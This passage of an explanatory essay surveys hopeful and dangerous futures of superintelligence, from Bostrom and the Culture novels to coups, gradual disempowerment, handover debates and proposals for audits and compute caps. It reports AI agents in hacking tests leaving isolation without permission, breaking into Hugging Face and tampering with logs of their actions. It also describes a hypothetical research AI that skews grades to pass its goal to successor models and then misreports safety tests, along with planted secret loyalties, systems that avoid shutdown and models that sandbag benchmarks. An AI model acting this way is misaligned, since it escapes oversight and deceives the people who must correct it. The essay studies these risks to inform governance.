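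Amodei ends *Machines of Loving Grace* with *The Player of Games* (1988), a novel in which a man from the Culture defeats the emperor of a brutal empire at the game that decides who rules it. Amodei takes the victory to show that fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to win in the end. He doesn't mention that a machine blackmailed the player into taking part, or that the Culture concealed its plan to use him to bring down the empire. The Culture's machines are kind, but they deceive people when they think the result is worth it.

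In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people cannot force the Minds, the AIs that run their society, to behave well. Minds could read human thoughts, for example, but almost all of them refuse to, and in *Excession* (1996) other ships shun one that does. The system works because the Minds have good characters and care what other Minds think of them. Banks gave them these traits by choice, but developers would have to find out whether a real system had them before relying on it.

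### A dictator and a hidden god

The physicist Max Tegmark considers a dozen possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), several of them benevolent. In the one he calls "benevolent dictator", a single superintelligence openly runs the world. It has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors for people with different interests, such as art, religion or games. People can move freely between sectors, but the AI watches everyone, enforces strict rules and lets nobody build a rival.

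In another future, an AI acts as a "protector god", looking after people so secretly that many doubt it exists. It steps in only in ways that let them still feel in control, perhaps by giving a scientist a hint that leads to a discovery.

People in the Culture know who runs their society and can leave it. The dictator's subjects also know, but they have nowhere else to go. People under the protector god don't know about the arrangement, so they can't object to it. They keep a strong sense of purpose, because scientists still have diseases to cure. But the AI lets people die of illnesses it could have cured, because a sudden end to disease would reveal its existence. The dictator cures everyone but leaves the scientists with nothing to discover. A benevolent machine apparently can't give people everything it could and also let them achieve it themselves.

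### What would be left to do?

Bostrom examined this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), ten years after *Superintelligence*. The book is written as a series of university lectures and assumes that people have safe AI, good government and nearly every technology that physics allows. Bostrom calls this a solved world and asks what could still give life purpose.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, because people could still fill their time with leisure. Deep redundancy would also remove the point of much leisure. People exercise to stay fit, but a pill could do that for them. They study to gain knowledge, but a machine might put it straight into their brains. They browse in shops to find things they like, but an AI system could know their taste better than they do. This is a harder problem than the one Amodei answers. The cyclist in his example accepts that others are faster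 but still has to train to get fitter, whereas under deep redundancy he could get fitter without training.

Bostrom's answer has five parts, and the first three don't depend on purpose. People could feel far more pleasure than anyone does today, a benefit he thinks critics of utopia underrate. Their experiences could also have worthwhile content, such as beauty or understanding, and so be more than drugged contentment. People could also do things for the sake of doing them, as dancers do. They could change their brains so as not to feel bored, though their lives might still be repetitive.

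The fourth part is artificial purpose, which people create by adopting goals that require their own effort. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and he thought that people in a utopia would spend their lives playing. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole only by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it in doesn't help. If the rules also forbid gaining skill from pills or brain implants, the golfer has to practise.

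If someone adopts a goal just to have one, they can easily abandon it when it becomes difficult. Bostrom suggests that people could set goals for one another, or alter their own minds so that they truly cared about their goals. Chess gives this idea some support, because people still devote their lives to the game even though computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s.

The fifth part consists of purposes that come from other people and from shared traditions. If a woman wants her father to speak at her wedding, no machine can do it for him. Someone may also want to keep a promise to a dead friend or take part in a religious ritual that requires human participants. These purposes look the most likely to survive because people can fulfill them without being better than a machine, but they depend on people continuing to want things from one another. Altman is confident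 that they will, while Amodei lists addiction to AI and romantic relationships with it among his worries. People might want less from one another if AI systems became better company.

People would mostly lose being needed as a source of purpose. A doctor in a solved world would have nobody to save. That is no reason to keep people ill, but the doctor would still lose something that games like golf can't replace. Bostrom therefore gives a good answer to the fear that life would be empty, but only a partial answer to the fear that what people did would matter less.

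Amodei's answer also applies to a world that people have had time to get used to. He notes that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting, yet modern people find other purposes. That change took thousands of years, but in a fast takeoff, a mathematician could lose the use of thirty years of training in a few months, long before people built a culture around doing mathematics for fun.

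### Who would the machines serve?

Every version of the hopeful case assumes that alignment works. Altman wants companies to solve it first, so that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is a social media feed, which is excellent at keeping people scrolling but takes no account of what they would want on reflection. A far more capable system with the same fault could produce a world of entertained people that an observer might easily mistake for a utopia.

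Altman's next step, after solving alignment, is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. Companies have not followed this order. Hundreds of millions of people already relied on ChatGPT every day when he wrote the essay, although nobody had solved alignment.

In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI by keeping chips from its adversaries, then share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Altman's approach could give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them, while Amodei's concentrates power and depends on the coalition to share later. Amodei acknowledged in 2026 that the tools democracies need against autocracies could also create tyranny at home.

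Alignment would not remove this problem, because a system can be perfectly aligned with an owner who doesn't want to share. If a company's AI found a cure for cancer, the company could still decide who got it and at what price. The Culture has no such owners, but its people depend entirely on the goodwill of the Minds. Altman argues that society should decide the broad limits on how people may use superintelligence, and should start discussing them soon.

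## Why might it be a dystopia?

The hopeful case depends on AI systems doing what people want and their owners sharing the benefits. If either condition fails, AI systems could take control for themselves, or a few people could use them to take control of everyone else. People could also lose their influence gradually without anyone seizing it. And even if people stayed in charge, AI could help someone create a weapon before anyone had a defence against it.

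### AI systems take control

An AI system could take control from people without hating them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach after someone switches the system off. A system with a goal its developers never intended could therefore have reasons to gather resources, avoid shutdown and hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. Researchers disagree about whether real systems would pursue goals this consistently.

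Some of this behaviour has already appeared. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 for private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. More capable agents might keep running on computers outside their developer's control, where they would be hard to contain.

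A fast takeoff adds to the danger because a flawed system would help build its successors. Suppose an AI that does research for a company has picked up a goal that nobody intended. It writes practice problems for the next model, grades the answers and runs the safety tests. It could teach the next model its own goal by giving slightly better grades to answers that fit that goal, then report that the tests had found nothing wrong. Ord warns that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one. Random errors, like those in Clark's example, make each generation a little less faithful to the original, but a deliberate change could last much longer because each generation would have a reason to repair any errors in it.

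People would also have less time to learn from mistakes. Suppose they need six months to notice such a flaw. If the company builds a new model once a year, they find the flaw while the flawed model is still the newest. If it builds one every month, they find the flaw six models later. The company must then either go back six generations or trust models that the flawed one helped to create. Ord adds that if each model is far more capable than the last, society can't learn from the smaller accidents that moderately powerful systems would have caused.

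The same feedback could instead make AI safer. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that companies will put millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the first of these systems are aligned well enough to make real progress, their successors will be better aligned and do better alignment research. If not, they may sabotage the research or do it badly. Davidson therefore expects alignment either to keep improving or to make little progress.

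On this view, the outcome depends almost entirely on the first systems to take over the research. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that alignment will protect people from extremely powerful AI, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones. A company might mistake a deceptive system for a well-aligned one, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because a deceptive system would try to look well aligned.

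### A few people take control

An AI system could do exactly what its owner wants and still help the owner seize a country. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone trying to take power illegally has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

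A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If each participant has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot with 10 people stays secret about 90 percent of the time. With 500 people, the chance is less than 1 percent. AI could make a plot with 10 people as powerful as one with 500.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty that would stay hidden until the government relied on the model. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, so the plotters might have to plant it only once. Or a few executives could keep the best systems for hacking, planning and persuasion to themselves.

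Chan and colleagues point out that courts, elections and rival states limit power only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. In a fast takeoff, a country might turn a modest military lead, for example in cyberspace, into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack first.

Competition could preserve some of these checks if other companies and countries soon obtained similar systems. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. That gap is fairly small at today's pace. If progress became ten times as fast, the same four-month delay would equal more than three years of today's progress.

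Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as the KGB unit refused to attack. Such a system might be more dependable than soldiers, who can be afraid or hate the other side. But the people with the most to gain from a coup might be able to retrain the system, so outsiders would have to check its original training and any later changes. Developers would also have to make sure that the system does not refuse legitimate orders, such as an order to shut down.

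A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would also have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned system might then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could still try and leave everyone else worse off.

### People lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no person or AI system set out to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that did not need people.

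The process could start in the economy. In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent. Companies sell coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and therefore much of their influence over what companies produce. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers more likely to use AI.

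People might at first be richer than ever, with income from investments or the government, while a growing share of the economy served AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very wealthy.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, which limits how harmful ideas can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, later models learned from them, and Meta's Llama 3.1 could slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The episode did little harm,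 but it showed that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and this has encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could become similarly unresponsive. It could also use AI to predict protests and stop them early, and to replace police officers who might have refused to stop them.

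Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If a government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can still buy things, but they now rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them.

Davidson accepts much of this, but thinks the likely result is extreme inequality of power rather than everyone losing power. Even without wages, the people who own companies, land and chips would still receive the profits. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. If alignment worked, the few people in charge of the leading countries and companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, then agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by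 misaligned AI. Losing all influence to a small elite would still be a disaster for most people.

*Also very rough response*, evidently by Jan Kulveit, mainly argues that people can formally own something without having real power over it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI system built for a government might serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. Another reply in the same discussion is that property is a less secure source of income than it looks. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may go hungry.

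Kings are an awkward example of a gradual loss of power. Another participant in the discussion recalls that Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both beheaded after resisting their parliaments, and that later British kings gave up their remaining powers with these events in mind. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and a peaceful surrender in others, which is much closer to the sudden takeover that people usually fear.

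Ordinary people might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later did the same to threshing machines. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has harmed. This could begin before superintelligence exists, because many people will act on what they expect to happen. He also expects Europe, the United States and China to take different paths, which would make it less likely that people lose influence in the same way everywhere.

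These are good reasons to expect a struggle, but people could still lose. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and Davidson's most reassuring point is that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond. A takeoff of a few months would remove most of that time. Workers could become unnecessary before they had organised a strike, and the government might stop needing their taxes before the next election.

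Some of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe as part of gradual disempowerment, such as those to property law, school systems and people's beliefs, usually take years, so a coup or an AI takeover might come first. Gradual disempowerment would then matter mainly for the damage it had already done, for instance by leaving fewer officials able to refuse an order. If nobody seized power during the takeoff, gradual disempowerment could continue afterwards, with much more capable AI systems to replace people.

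### New weapons arrive before defences

People could keep full control of AI and still use it to create weapons faster than anyone could create defences. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while a company has to manufacture a vaccine and health workers have to give it to each person.

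The COVID-19 pandemic showed how little of the delay in getting a new vaccine comes from design. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, by which time more than 1.5 million people had died worldwide. An AI system that designed the vaccine in one minute would have saved only a few days.

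Exponential growth makes such delays dangerous. If infections keep doubling every week, they grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks and a millionfold in twenty. Even a good defence could be far too late for the first wave if it takes eleven months to arrive.

The mismatch is smaller for computer attacks, because AI can find and repair weaknesses at computer speed. Defenders may still lose time while organisations test and install the repairs. The order of discoveries also matters, because a model that can help design a virus could appear before developers can reliably prevent its misuse, even if those safeguards would have been ready a year later.

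Governments also need time to decide how to respond. Forethought quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. Forethought also lists drone swarms and weapons nobody has yet thought of among the dangers that could arrive in quick succession. A government might handle any one of these well but fail to handle several within a few months.

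Attackers face physical limits as well. Someone with a design for a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make it. Chan and colleagues also note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments and supply chains take time. In some fields, better AI may help defenders more than attackers.

Some defences work against threats that nobody has identified yet. Masks and air filters block many different viruses, and a country can stockpile them. It can also keep vaccine factories ready and monitor sewage for unfamiliar diseases. These measures reduce the attacker's advantage, but a country has to set them up before it needs them, and a fast takeoff might leave too little time.

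### Is comfortable passivity a harm?

Suppose people avoid all these disasters and AI systems look after them well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, where citizens still vote but have little effect on what the government does. At the extreme, they compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". But farmers raise cattle for their own purposes, and it would be less obvious what was wrong if the machines cared about the people they fed and housed.

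E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) gives one answer. People live alone in small underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, music and conversation at the press of a button. They dislike meeting in person and come to worship the Machine. When it starts to fail, they complain about the spoiled music and the foul air, then get used to them. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more, and the apparatus that repairs it is breaking down too. When it finally stops, the people underground die. The only hope is a few exiles on the surface who have learned to live without it.

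The danger in Forster's story is dependence. Dependence is not always harmful. Few people in a modern city could grow their own food or repair the power grid, but they can rely on farmers and engineers who can. In Forster's story, nobody is left who understands the systems well enough to fix them. The people's comfort is real, but it hides a risk that grows as they forget how to do things for themselves.

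Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) depicts a dystopia in which the machines never fail. Humanoid robots arrive in a small American town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They interpret harm so broadly that people may no longer drive cars, use sharp tools or even open doors for themselves. When the robots' inventor tries to stop them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. The main character, afraid of the same treatment, insists that he is happy too, and he ends the story sitting with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

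The robots in this story want nothing for themselves and never break their directive. The inventor designed that directive around safety and left out most of the other things people value. Asking people whether they are happy would not reveal the mistake, because the unhappy ones either hide their unhappiness or undergo surgery.

Many people would deny that the operation made the inventor better off, though someone who thinks that only pleasant feelings matter might say it did. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom suggests why they would deny it. Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, so a slave is unfree even if the master is gentle. By this standard, people under an all-powerful machine would be unfree even if it never forbade them anything.

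People accept some protections that limit their choices, such as seat belt laws and food safety rules, but they can campaign to change them and sometimes succeed. Williamson's townspeople can't. Passivity therefore seems most harmful when people can't end it. Someone who lets an AI system run their household has given up little if they can dismiss it next week, but a population that could never dismiss its AI systems could not correct a mistake, even if everyone was comfortable. This worry is separate from whether life would still have meaning, because people could have plenty of worthwhile things to do and still have no say in how they were governed.

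### Would slow adoption keep people in control?

Some researchers think such futures are too remote to guide policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Invention is only the first stage, after which companies have to build products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models, the code editors companies built on them, and the simple apps individuals now create with those editors. Most of the stages depend on people and institutions, and rules slow the process further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

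Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. They argue that people decide whether an AI system may spend money or control machinery, however capable it is. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI, which would keep people in charge.

They say their argument does not cover a fast takeoff. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, a legal journal, they explain that because they reject such scenarios, they see no need to picture a world further ahead. They argue that people early in the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile. If superintelligence did arrive, they say, people would then be better placed to prepare for what came next. This is sensible advice if change is slow, but in a fast takeoff people might have only months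 to prepare.

Evidence from the job market has partly supported them. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May 2026 that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace. But jobs can survive for years after a technology could do much of the work, so this is better evidence of slow adoption than of limits on what AI can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position without abandoning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they answered common misunderstandings and explained why it is hard to find middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable, but questions whether the word suits a world where human chief executives leave many decisions to AI. In a January 2026 recording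 for the podcast Future Knowledge (2026), Kapoor still described AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that human institutions shape. Narayanan later extended this view to AI research with his argument about human bottlenecks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that self-improvement would make these estimates of AI's limits obsolete. It predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and then be able to do many of the things Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't.

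Slow adoption would help most against gradual disempowerment, because people can't lose their place in the economy or the government until AI takes over their work. It would help less against an attacker, who wouldn't need a regulator's approval, or against a coup by a government that had automated only its army. A misaligned system might need even less adoption, since it could begin by taking over the research of a single AI company. AI companies also adopt AI much faster than hospitals or courts do, as the rapid rise in AI-written code at Anthropic showed.

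## Should people hand decisions over, and could they take them back?

On 25 November 2026, Axios made public a dispute among AI companies in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told Axios that some employees there shared the view that humanity would hand authority over to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, as long as it could do so safely.

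Executives at other companies had already spoken against this idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the expectation of a handover in a Harvard lecture, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

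Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, even if it would do so more efficiently, but he distinguished this from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he thinks letting AI complete whole tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, but that companies may need to limit how independently it develops more powerful AI. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

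Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. In February he had said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address such remarks. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writing supports a handover and that other Anthropic leaders have supported one more explicitly. But Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

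Amodei's distinction is useful, but enough tasks can amount to government. Deciding one planning application is a task, but an AI system that decides every application in a country for ten years also determines where people live and which towns grow.

### Better decisions, made sooner

Supporters of delegation often use the example of self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, people who keep driving put lives at risk for no good reason. Mills writes that Amodei and others reason similarly about disease and disasters. On this view, if AI can demonstrably handle these better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

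Human decisions are also slow. During a cyberattack that spreads in seconds, a system that has to wait for an official's approval may be useless. A fast takeoff would create many more decisions with short deadlines, so waiting for people would do more harm.

The essayist Scott Alexander goes much further in a passage quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction, and he suggests asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit". If such a system understood what was good for people better than they did, their instructions could only hinder it. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that a system had this understanding.

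Evidence that AI drives or diagnoses better than people is a good reason to let it do those jobs, but a much weaker reason to let it govern. The evidence for self-driving cars is unusually good because they make millions of journeys and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. A manufacturer can also recall a faulty model. A country, however, has only one government at a time, and its citizens disagree about what counts as success.

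Mowshowitz is more reluctant. He doesn't consider a handover a good solution, but he thinks the alternatives critics propose would either be worse or collapse. People who tried to stay in charge of systems far more capable than themselves might lose control anyway, and in a less orderly way. The only alternative he knows of that would be better than a handover is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, people who oppose a handover should also oppose building superintelligence until someone has a better plan.

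### Legitimacy, self-government and mistakes

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in the process and understand it. Algorithms could make better decisions than officials and still fail this test. Danaher based this argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing best doesn't entitle someone to be in charge. He considered whether people could resist algorithmic systems or adapt to them, and was pessimistic about both.

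People could vote for a handover, and their consent would count for something, but a permanent handover would also bind those who voted against it and those born later. A vote looks unlikely if people at AI companies think the outcome is already settled. One of them told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but he saw no alternative. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public.

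Many people also value governing themselves for its own sake. The residents of a well-run colony may want independence even if they expect to run the railways worse at first. But few people would accept a million extra deaths for the right to run their own vaccine programme. Whether to hand decisions over therefore depends partly on how much better the machine's decisions are and how much freedom people would give up to get them.

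The need to correct mistakes is a stronger objection because it applies even if self-government has no value of its own. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. A country that keeps control this year can still hand it over next year, but once it hands control over, it may be unable to take it back. This is a good reason to wait when people are unsure whether a system is aligned, unless waiting is so dangerous that they might not get another chance.

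### A budget nobody can explain

Suppose a country lets an AI system write its national budget. After five years, hospital waiting times and the national debt have both fallen. The system has also closed a rural railway and spent the money on harbours. It cannot explain that choice in terms a person could follow, but its forecasts keep coming true.

If the system is judged by its results, the country should keep it. If its health budgets save 5,000 more lives a year than parliament's would, parliament needs a very good reason to take back budgeting. The system could also adjust spending the day after an earthquake, whereas legislatures bargain for months over an annual budget.

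Danaher objects that people can't challenge a decision when nobody can give them the reasons for it. If a system closes a railway, residents of a town on the line will want to know why they lost their trains, and a minister can only tell them that the system is usually right. Judging whether a system decides well also involves a political choice, because a budget can be good for pensioners and bad for schoolchildren. If the system decides how much each group matters, it is governing, even if its calculations are correct.

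Parliament could set the goals and let the system work out the spending, which would turn much of the budget into a task in Amodei's sense. But goals conflict in ways that nobody foresees, and each time the system settled such a conflict, it would make a political decision that parliament had not considered.

Five good years are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If the system had a 5 percent chance of a disastrous mistake each year, it would have a 77 percent chance of getting through five years without one. Without an explanation, parliament could not easily tell such a system from a safe one.

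But parliament could limit the damage by giving the system authority for only one year at a time and paying human economists to write a complete alternative budget every year. It could also require a separate vote on anything hard to undo, such as selling land or tearing up railway track. Residents could appeal to an official with the power and money to restore their trains. Under these conditions, accepting a budget that nobody can explain might be reasonable. If the economists had left and parliament no longer knew how to write a budget, relying on even an excellent system would be a serious risk.

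Many parliaments already let central banks set interest rates, partly because politicians might cut rates before an election. But central bankers publish their reasons, deal with a narrow subject and work under laws that parliament can change. The budget system would have a much wider job and give no reasons, so it would need tighter limits.

### Which choices can wait?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that solving alignment and leaving the rest to superintelligence would work for only some of these difficulties. People can reasonably put off a problem that will still be there when aligned superintelligence arrives, because they will have much better advice by then. The paper argues that waiting does not work for problems that arise earlier, or for those where the chance to act disappears earlier. The table applies this test to some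 examples.

| Choice | Can it wait for aligned superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| How to cure a rare disease | Yes, though some patients will die in the meantime |
| How to defend against an engineered virus | No, because a weaker AI system could help someone design one first |
| How to divide the resources of space | Probably not, because countries may refuse to share once one is clearly ahead |
| Who controls the first superintelligence | No, because someone will control it from the day it exists, unless it controls itself |

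Uncertainty makes some agreements easier to reach. Two countries with an even chance of winning a race both have a reason to promise that the winner will share. Once one has won, it has much less reason to make that promise. The best time to negotiate may therefore be before anyone knows how the technology will work, although negotiators will then know least about what to ask for.

Early decisions could also lock in mistakes. A 2027 treaty that assigned control of superintelligence might look foolish by 2030, when people would know more. Rules with an expiry date would reduce this risk. So would agreements about how to decide later, such as a promise that no single company or country will make the choice alone.

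### How to see what is happening

People cannot reverse a decision they don't know about. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use new systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. They want governments to consider requiring standardised reports from these companies. The reports would cover the pace of algorithmic progress, what limits it, and AI's share of the research. They would also describe how each company oversees its AI systems, including how it decides to give them more responsibility and what has gone wrong.

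Companies could also report their generation times, as Ord suggests. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. If a company reported that its generation time had fallen from six months to three months and then to six weeks, a regulator would have some warning before the next scores came out.

A company could report false figures, so someone has to check them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent auditors test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants. Such auditors would have closed the loophole for internal use in *AI 2027*.

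Computing power may be the easiest thing to audit. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that almost every limit short of switching off the chips depends on such verified reports. For example, a company that promised to delay using a new model could still use it on unmonitored chips.

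### How to slow down or stop

Ord lists several restrictions that laws or company policies could place on self-improvement, including limits on how much capabilities may increase each month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches set levels of capability. In the earlier example of a software-driven explosion, training efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, or about 17 percent growth a month. A limit of 10 percent a month would stretch every doubling to 7.3 months. Nine doublings would then take about five and a half years instead of 17 months, and the ninth would take more than seven months instead of about two weeks.

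The hard part of capping AI progress is deciding what to measure. A limit on training efficiency would miss a new method that made the same model much better at planning. A limit on benchmark scores would encourage companies to make their models score badly on purpose, or would stop working once the best models got nearly everything right. Mowshowitz reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people need to cap the rate of progress to stay in control but does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

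Pausing at a set threshold avoids the need for a continuous measure, but the pause has to start early enough. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every two months and tests detect its level four months late. By the time a test shows that AI has reached the threshold, the ability is four times as high. A regulator would have to set the threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level to stop in time. The rule also needs to specify what would end the pause, such as a test showing that people can detect sabotage. Otherwise, the company might end the pause out of impatience, or the pause might never end.

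Governments could also limit how much computing power companies spend on research that makes AI more capable, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In one of their illustrations, a company cuts such research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to agree on something more durable.

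All of this takes preparation, because an emergency plan that officials first read during an intelligence explosion would probably come too late. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work out in advance with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting everything down. They also recommend running the riskiest systems on networks with no outside connection, and practising with war games.

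### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for a long delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The group recommends the plan and doesn't predict that governments will follow it, but it does try to predict what would happen if they did. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, announcement of *AI 2040*, 2026).

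In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what companies are doing and enforce the rules. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware.

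Openness would make cheating easier to detect and would stop one company from getting far ahead in secret. It would also spread dangerous methods to people outside the agreement. Deterrence is also risky, because a government that wrongly suspected cheating might attack data centres. The plan relies on good verification to keep both risks small.

Its timeline may already be too slow. In November 2026, several members of the same group expected an AI system to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments slowed progress. If they are right, a deal in 2029 could come after the most dangerous period. That doesn't count against the policies, but governments would have to adopt them much sooner.

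A delay also leaves open whether people should eventually hand over control. Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover yet. Eleven more years would give people time to study AI systems and hold a real debate, but they could still choose a handover, which Teslo opposes.

### What was in force by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the measures closest to these proposals were voluntary. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, a voluntary framework. One of the policy's thresholds concerns automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two.

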